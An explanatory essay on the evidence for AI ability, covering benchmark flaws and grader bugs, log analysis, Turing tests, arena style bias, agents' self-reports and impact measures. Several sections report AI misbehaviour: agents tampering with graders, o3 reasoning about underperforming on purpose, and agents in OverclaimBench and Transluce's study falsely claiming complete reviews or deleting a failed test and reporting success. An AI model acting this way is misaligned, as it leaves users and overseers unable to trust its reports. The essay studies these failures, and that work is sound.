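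The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than test scores (34.9 points without it), and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

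They rejected some patches for failing to fix the reported problem or for breaking other code, which the tests had missed. In those cases the score lacks internal validity, even as a measure of fixing bugs. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is a problem of external validity. The headline figure of one half includes both kinds of rejection. Over successive Claude models, failures shifted from broken code towards poor style.

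METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figure of one half may be out of date. METR also found that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading models of each period.

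METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on only 27 tasks, and on one of them maintainers accepted a patch that had failed them. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI searched among the tasks that were hardest for a model, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

The maintainers read finished patches, not trajectories. In the notation for evaluations, X was still the patch, and only E changed, from a set of tests to an experienced person. The study therefore supports using better judges, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to read the agent's steps.

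### Log analysis as a method

Kirgis and colleagues make the case for reading the steps. They read hundreds of public logs from agent benchmarks, grouped the problems they found, and compared the groups with reports from organisations that test AI for safety. In one group, the score is too high because the agent looked up answers, took shortcuts or tampered with the grader. The table gives examples from the other groups.

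| What happens to the evidence | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score is too low | Missing software | Installing missing Python packages improved performance on a hacking test by 10% |
| | Strict marking | Narrow limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench by 17% |
| | Refusals | Evaluators counted a model that declined a hacking task as unable to do it |
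| | Deliberate underperformance | o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty |
| The ability may not carry over | Limits on resources | Success at simulated cyberattacks kept rising up to 50 million tokens |
| | Recurring obstacles | Web agents kept getting stuck on CAPTCHAs |
| The score hides a danger | Costly actions | Agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount |
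| | Broken rules | Web agents violated policies about asking the user first |

Finding a striking example in a log is easy, and it may mean very little. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for doing better:

1. *Define a validity target.* The evaluator decides which inference to test, because this determines how much evidence is enough. If the question is whether an agent ever deletes a database, a person can check the few alarms by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing a case. If the question is which habits go with success, false alarms matter as well.
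2. *Confirm that the log contains what the question needs.* Without the full instructions, for example, a reader can't tell cheating from a permitted method.
3. *Get reliable labels.* The evaluator writes a rubric, which is a set of rules for recognising the behaviour, and refines it on example logs. People then check the labels, preferably on logs that played no part in writing the rubric.
4. *Relate the labels to the outcomes.* If agents attempt a shortcut only in runs that they go on to fail, the shortcut hasn't inflated the score.

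An evaluator can measure how strongly a behaviour is associated with success by calculating a *risk ratio*, P(success | behaviour) / P(success | no behaviour). A ratio of 2 means that agents succeed twice as often in runs where the behaviour occurs as in runs where it doesn't. The behaviour may not have caused the difference, and Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

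### What 21,730 runs contained

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the largest of these exercises. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour matching a rubric. The main log results come from 1,634 transcripts on three of the benchmarks, and people checked a sample of what the tool flagged.

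In two of those benchmarks, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. In about 40% of failed tasks across the three, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles did not necessarily cause those failures. On two benchmarks, almost every run contained a failed tool call, including the successful ones, so a failed call alone is weak evidence of why a task failed.

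Agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, and agents that checked their results were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed. Self-correction and checking may well help, but mistakes are also easier to correct on easy tasks, which agents are more likely to complete anyway. These comparisons don't separate the two explanations.

Log analysis is more convincing when it finds clear errors in an agent's behavior or in the evaluation itself. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore submitted an explanation for abstaining, and the grader marked it wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also found that an official scaffold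 for τ-bench included test tasks among the examples it showed the model. They discarded that scaffold's results, but had already paid for the runs.

### Scoring repeated success

τ-Bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer who wants to change a booking, cancel a flight or get a refund. The agent has to follow the airline's written policy and use its database. An agent that gets this right four times out of five would still annoy a lot of customers, so the usual score is *pass^k*, the probability that the agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks:

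pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, and cᵢ is how many of them succeeded. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one task, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five runs, and in C(8, 5) = 56 of them all five succeeded. The estimate for this task is 56/252, or about 0.22.

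Counting the combinations gives an unbiased estimate. Raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises the fifth power by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

Pass^k distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 0.5. An agent that solves each task in 5 of its 10 runs has the same average, but its pass^5 is 1/252, or about 0.004. Flawed tasks also lower pass^k, because even a perfect agent scores zero on a task whose answer key is wrong.

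### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth that differed between the answer key and the database, or a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price. When the researchers excluded all 25, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

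Most of the rise in average pass^5, from 20.8% over 50 tasks to 40.0% over 25, comes from dropping tasks that scored near zero, not from the discovery of hidden ability. The scores add up to 10.4 for all 50 tasks and 10.0 for the 25 that were kept, so the 25 excluded tasks contributed only 0.4, an average of 1.6%. Dropping 25 tasks with scores that low nearly doubles the average whether they are broken or just very hard.

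The researchers also examined low-scoring tasks, starting with those on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and more capable agents did relatively worse. They used what they found to write their rubric. The second criterion is useful because stronger agents should do better on a task that is only difficult. But the researchers applied the rubric only to failed runs, so they could find correct runs that the grader had failed but not bad runs that it had passed, such as the empty responses that τ-bench accepts. The corrected figure of 40.0% might therefore be too high.

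There is still strong evidence that many tasks were broken, but it comes from examining the tasks, not from the doubling. No agent, for example, can upgrade a cabin with a tool that changes only the price. A separate audit by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had already flagged in their own audit before discovering Amazon's. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, when about half would have matched by chance.

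Model judges using the same rubric flagged more tasks than either group of people did. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The researchers considered about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged to be sound, and an evaluator who trusted its labels would have dropped 70% of the benchmark.

The logs were more useful for studying how agents coped with pushy customers, which the score couldn't show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy didn't allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. An airline would want to know this, since real customers will try the same thing. The factor of four is rough because it comes from only 13 tasks.

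### When the grader doesn't run

Until late 2026, the results on HAL's own version of this airline test seemed to show that general-purpose scaffolds perform worse than specialized ones. HAL had run nine models with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold made for τ-bench, and Generalist, which is meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling.

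Liu traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply. In those cases the grader never ran, and HAL recorded a zero. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu scored the ungraded conversations using the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

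Much of this gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, where the rule passes any run that changes nothing, so some of these passes may reflect very little work. On tasks that do require a change, Generalist rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed runs on those tasks, the agent's own actions include the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded solved tasks as failures. The comparison between the two scaffolds is still fair because the same lenient rule applies to both.

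Other errors affected the logs themselves. To work out the correct final state of the database, the grader replays the official solution in the agent's environment, and the software adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had taken no action, yet the record showed the whole correct sequence. A researcher could have mistaken that sequence for evidence of the agent's competence, because the records didn't distinguish the agent's actions from the grader's.

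HAL also counted some model calls twice when adding up costs, so it listed one $74.99 run at $149.98. On a related benchmark, τ²-bench, a new version of the grading software misread four old files and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. The resulting scores were 59 to 82 points lower, with no sign in the scores themselves of an error.

The HAL team confirmed Liu's three findings about its leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but the archived scores remain unchanged. The missing grades probably don't explain the low scores in the τ-Bench study by Kirgis and colleagues, who used a tool-calling scaffold. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs that the grader scored, label each recorded action with its source, and name the version of the grading software behind each score. Readers who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have had reason to doubt the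 score.

### Right answers marked wrong

As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with answer keys come from errors in the keys. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. They initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several. When consulted, the experts who had supplied the problems found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected version each time. After these corrections, Astra had failed only one of the 50 problems in the more realistic of the study's two settings.

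In the other setting, models couldn't look anything up, but they still solved problems whose notation a human would have needed to find in an earlier paper. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The problems themselves were new, so this isn't contamination, unlike the recited SWE-bench fixes. It is a legitimate advantage, like that of a physicist who knows the literature by heart.

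*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics? (2026)* found the same problem on a larger scale. It examined 98 physics questions on which the grader had rejected the model's answers, all from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. It attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Excluding the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47.28% to 78.66%.

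The same objection applies to this rise as to the one on τ-Bench, because the model had apparently got the excluded questions wrong. The second half of the audit found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids. The objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the reviewers repaired 29 of the flawed questions and dropped only one. The average score rose from 61.00% to 87.24%, and dropping one question can account for little more than one point of that increase.

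A bias remains if reviewers recheck only the answers that the grader rejected, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, the grader accepts the wrong answer and nobody rechecks it. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong result by accident in a long calculation, but they might both copy an error from the literature. To measure how often shared mistakes are accepted, auditors would also have to recheck a random sample of accepted answers.

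### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Most of these faults are mistakes in building or running a test, so building and running tests properly could prevent them. Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that evaluators may not need to read logs if the tasks are clear, the answers are secret and the grader works. But they argue that as tasks get longer and agents more capable, even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, and that evaluators learn about the unforeseen ones by looking at what agents did.

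The history of SWE-bench mostly supports them. OpenAI had three developers screen every task for SWE-bench Verified, but at least 16% of the tasks still turned out to be flawed. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be an improvement, but about 30% of its tasks were broken. Logs helped reveal the flaws, as the first filter in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro examined the models' attempts alongside the instructions and tests. Reading logs is therefore part of building better benchmarks rather than an alternative to it, because it helps developers find what needs fixing.

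Some benchmark designs do remove whole classes of error. On an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and can run the original program as often as it likes to check details the documentation leaves unclear, so it is much less likely to be graded on something it had no way of knowing. The design doesn't prevent a model from remembering the original program's code.

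Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks people mainly need to draw narrower conclusions from scores. A model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, will probably do well on similar questions, but he thinks the benchmark was never meant to show how much a model would help a working scientist. He makes an exception for cheating, such as training on the test. That exception is large, given what happened to SWE-bench Verified, and a score alone can't show whether there was cheating. Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks remain useful, but points out that people want to generalise from them and that it is hard to say which tasks are similar.

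If a benchmark has well-specified tasks, private answers and a tested grader, evaluators can reasonably draw modest conclusions from its scores without studying all the logs. They would still be wise to read some, particularly when a score jumps or stops rising. Reading logs is most valuable when the agent can access the internet or the grader, or when success depends on recently changed software.

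### Flawed scores and forecasts of progress

Some forecasters have expected too little AI progress, even though contamination and weak graders could suggest that benchmark scores overstate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median prediction for 2025 was close on most of the benchmarks it covered. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and models reached 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

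Forecasts for 2026 have gone out of date faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.

Forecasts of benchmark scores don't show whether the scores are valid. If test answers leak, scores rise faster than ability, and a forecaster who judged ability correctly will look too pessimistic. Forecasts about new mathematics mostly avoid this problem, because a proof that doesn't exist yet can't leak. The Planned Obsolescence post's author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the author decided that this prediction had failed too, but found on checking that the case was less clear.

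## Fluent output as evidence of ability

Most people who use AI judge a model's ability from what it writes and never look at a benchmark or a log. The text is usually *fluent*, meaning well formed, suited to the request and confident in tone.

Fluent text can be false. A model can also write fluently about an idea without understanding it well enough to apply it to a changed problem. An agent's fluent report on its own work may not match what the agent did. This last failure is the easiest to check, because evaluators can compare the report with the agent's log.

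### From good writing to good thinking

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* points out that people impressed by language models tend to turn this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". This doesn't follow, because Tegnér's line allows for someone who writes clearly but thinks dimly. A model that writes clearly may still think clearly.

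The inference from fluency to ability needs several premises:

1. The text is fluent.
2. Writing fluently about this subject requires knowing it and thinking it through.
3. The writer did that thinking and didn't copy the text from someone else.
4. Anyone who can think the subject through in writing can also do the task in question.
5. So the writer can do the task.

These premises are fairly safe for people. There are exceptions, such as plagiarists (premise 3) and football commentators who can't play (premise 4), but someone who writes a clear page about tax law has usually spent time on the subject. Premise 2 is much weaker for language models. Their initial training rewards predicting the next word of human text, so they learn to write like an expert whether or not they have the expert's knowledge.

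Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(able | fluent) / P(unable | fluent) = [P(fluent | able) / P(fluent | unable)] × [P(able) / P(unable)]

Suppose that 90% of people who understand a subject can write a fluent page about it, and 30% of people who don't understand it can too. The ratio of these rates is 3, so a fluent page triples the odds that its writer understands the subject. If a model writes a fluent page 99% of the time whether or not it understands the subject, the ratio is 1 and the page doesn't change the odds. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured a similar change where people now write with AI.

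Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the job site Freelancer.com after it gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on work histories. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one.

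Fluent writing may never have been a very strong sign of ability. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that before language models, readable writing only modestly improved a paper's chances of acceptance. Readability also differs from complexity, and neither is quite the same as fluency.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call the inference from fluent language to an ability to think the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They divide skill with language into two parts. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts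 and an understanding of other people.

In humans, language and thought rely on different parts of the brain. Brain scans show that the language areas respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or work through a logic problem. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can sometimes still play chess and reason about causes. Their abilities show that people can think without language, but the fallacy of treating fluent output as evidence of ability concerns the opposite case, language without thought. GPT-2, an early language model, is a better example of that. When asked to continue "The meaning of life is", it wrote that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but means very little.

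*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to a sharp distinction between language and thought. Even if adults use separate brain mechanisms for them, the two may not have developed separately, and language may shape thinking in ways that tests of aphasia don't cover. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of the mind, but evaluators need only the weaker claim that a test of one skill isn't a test of the other.

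Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished physics calculations show that the judgment about functional competence is out of date. Readers couldn't have learned of the improvement from the models' prose, which was already good.

### Turing tests with language models

Turing tests offer some evidence about what readers respond to, because the interrogator sees only text and can ask anything. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human.

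Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They picked it in 36% when it had only minimal instructions. They picked ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, in 23%. Both GPT-4.5 conditions used the same model, so the difference came from how it presented itself. Longer conversations didn't help interrogators much. In a repeat with 15-minute games, they chose GPT-5 with the slangy persona 59% of the time.

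Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Some of the most accurate verdicts relied on a witness's lack of knowledge, since a person is less likely than a model to know an obscure fact. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. To pass, a model may even have to hide some of its ability. They add that a model has to seem more human than an actual person to win, so avoiding obvious giveaways isn't enough.

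A study in Finland found that colloquial language was an unreliable sign that a writer was human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has less training data than English and a large gap between its formal and spoken forms. But in 36 games, interrogators made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, with 3 undecided. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 rounds and were right in only 2. In earlier experiments, language had been the most reliable way to catch humans posing as members of a group they didn't belong to.

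Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the model. The same problem affects a newer and harder variant, in which a system imitates a particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built from one author's messages. Interrogators chose it over that author's friends in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Machines are still easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

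### What wins a vote

In a Turing test, judges decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but they don't rate its quality. Arenas come closer to measuring quality. An *arena* is a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site then uses the votes to rank the models.

The latest large study of style in an arena is by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, who analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site. They estimated the probability that answer A beats answer B as

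P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

Here β is the voters' general preference for a model, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a style feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Ranking models by β alone adjusts for style.

With all the features included, an answer's odds of winning were 11.0% higher for each additional standard deviation of bold text, 8.3% higher for length and 16.8% higher for vocabulary variety. Even the largest of these effects is small for a single vote, raising the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to about 54%. But each model's style is consistent across answers, so the effects add up. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site, which has its own adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-5.3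 ranked 47th without that adjustment and 1st with it.

Researchers disagree about which features matter most. *WorldPM* (2025) found that length mattered more than formatting in its preference data. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate.

It is also unclear whether style misleads voters. Bold text may win votes for answers that don't deserve them, or better models may also organise their answers better. If style were only a distraction, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match, the correlation with the index fell from 0.72 for the raw ranking to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

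The adjustment therefore brought no visible improvement, although the sample of 38 models is too small to be conclusive and didn't include GPT-5.3. A better test would show voters the same content in different styles.

### What fluency does show

The correlation of 0.72 means that readers' preferences contain a lot of information about ability. Voters see an answer's content as well as its style, so fluency alone can't explain their preferences.

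Fluency is direct evidence of formal competence, which was an achievement for language models. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of a simple statistical model, trained on *Moby-Dick*, that continued "The meaning of life is" with "gulped and gone". When models produced text like this, fluency was a useful way to tell systems apart. It is less useful now that nearly all current models are fluent.

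The content of a model's fluent output also matters. People write down much of what they know, so a system that learns to predict text well picks up some of that knowledge. Relevant replies to a long series of unexpected questions are better evidence of ability than one polished essay, because no system could have stored all those replies in advance, as Shieber's argument about memorizing machines shows.

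Plain writing, however, is poor evidence that a model lacks ability. Several of the more concise models in the French arena moved up once presentation no longer counted in the ranking.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Fluency is most likely to mislead when an agent has done a long job and the user reads only its final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision about whether to release payment software, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next sprint. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files and contains one to four planted defects. Every commercial model tested had room in its context window for all the files in a task.

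The researchers ran twelve models, usually 20 times on each task, for a total of 1,140 runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. In the prompts, the researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and they did not pressure it to lie. A program then used the log to identify which files the agent had read, and a model judge compared that list with the final report.

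| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files out and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files out but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't disclose the gap. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report, and the rate varied by model from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example they print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

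Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim didn't cause the misses, though many of those honest runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Reading the relevant lines matters most. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the lines needed to find them, and 1.8% otherwise. The false claim is harmful because a user who believes the review was complete has little reason to look again.

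Models sometimes read the right file and still misjudged it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it described the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. In those runs it also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have reproduced a familiar version of the argument without checking the one it was given.

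### Is selective reading a fault?

A sensible person preparing a one-page brief from 519 documents might search for the important ones and skip the rest. An agent that does the same isn't necessarily doing bad work, but OverclaimBench classes a run as incomplete even if the agent missed only one file.

Smyth and colleagues allow for this with a lenient definition of reading. A file counts as *touched* if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file, even in a search result, so an agent can touch hundreds of files with a few broad searches. Lines read by a subagent, a second agent that the first gives part of the job, count too. The judge also can't mark an agent down for reading only part of a file it touched. This probably makes the results too generous. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

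The objection still partly applies to the 67.9%, which is better read as a measure of incomplete coverage than of poor work. It is much weaker against the 80.4%, because an agent that reads selectively can tell the user that it did. In one run, Claude Opus 5 listed the proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Failing to mention a gap is more debatable than making a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had opened only 136 of them. A strict reader could exclude such cases and count only explicit false claims, which still appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs.

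In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to delegate to subagents. These agents reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9% for agents that had to work alone. Delegation raised the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

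The cause of the misleading reports is uncertain. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because graders can't always tell whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this explanation.

### Lower rates in real use

Ordinary coding sessions seem to contain far fewer serious cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of about 8,600 real sessions by the research organisation Transluce. The study looked for *overselling*, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the log supports. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

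Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions of its own, or about 1% of the two combined. The rate of around 2% in its summary comes only from the SWE-chat sessions.

It would be wrong to compare this directly with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which covers only runs where the agent had left something out. The share of all runs with a misleading report is

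P(misleading) = P(incomplete) × P(misleading | incomplete) = 0.679 × 0.804 ≈ 0.55

Even the 55% and 1% figures measure different things. Transluce counted only severe cases, in which the overselling was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Failing to mention a few unopened files would often not qualify. Transluce also designed its model judge to avoid false alarms.

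Smyth and colleagues also made their tasks long and demanding, partly because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Many real sessions are probably shorter and easier, and an agent that finishes the job has no unfinished work to hide. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

So Transluce's figure is the better guide to how often ordinary coding sessions go badly wrong in this way, while OverclaimBench's applies better when someone hands an agent hundreds of files and reads only the summary. In that case, the user can ask for a list of the files the agent opened, as long as the list comes from the log and not from the agent.

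## Real-world impact as evidence of ability

Besides test scores and fluent answers, people judge AI by its effects on work and markets. An *impact measure* is a number that records such an effect. The common ones are easy to understand, but any of them can rise even when the model's abilities stay the same.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People or firms that use a system | Free access, or adding it to software people already have |
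| Revenue | What customers pay | Higher prices, more salespeople |
| Time saved | Hours a task takes without AI, minus hours with it | Quicker checking, a better choice of tasks |
| Output | Lines of code, papers or other products | Longer or less useful products |
| Money earned by an agent | Its balance after running a real or simulated business | Cheating customers, weak competitors |

### From ability to impact

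A model's ability can have an impact only if people adopt the model, give it suitable tasks, and check and correct its work, and only if the price makes this worthwhile. Firms often also have to spend money on things such as training or cleaner data, which economists call *complementary investment* because it makes the new technology more valuable.

Suppose 200 employees of a firm each give a model 10 tasks a week. A task takes h = 1 hour by hand. Prompting the model and checking its answer takes c = 0.4 hours. The model succeeds with probability p = 0.6, and when it fails the employee does the task by hand. Then

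hours saved = users × tasks × (p × h − c) = 200 × 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 400 a week

The same model would save 800 hours if 400 employees used it. It would also save 800 hours if the original 200 employees found tasks at which it succeeds 80% of the time, or if automatic tests cut checking time to 0.2 hours. With all three changes, it would save 2,400 hours. A better model that succeeded at 80% of the old tasks would also save 800 hours, so someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the model improved.

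Impact can also be negative even when a model can do some of the work. If the model succeeded at a third of the tasks, the firm would lose about 133 hours a week.

Scientists seem to choose tasks that suit the model. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a summary in Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. Scientists also correct the model's work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. They followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The finished work therefore reflects the scientist's ability as well as the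 model's.

Revenue growth can also mislead as a measure of the pace of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that the post covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total was bound to grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

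### Developers who felt faster

The best way to separate AI's effect from everything else is to decide at random who uses it and when. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers worked on large projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

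The researchers estimated

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a positive S means that AI made the work slower. Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact S was +19%, which means that a task of 100 minutes took about 119 with AI, while the developers thought it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

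The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the work feel faster.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They were also quick without AI because they knew the code. In the invented firm's terms, p was low, c was high and h was small.

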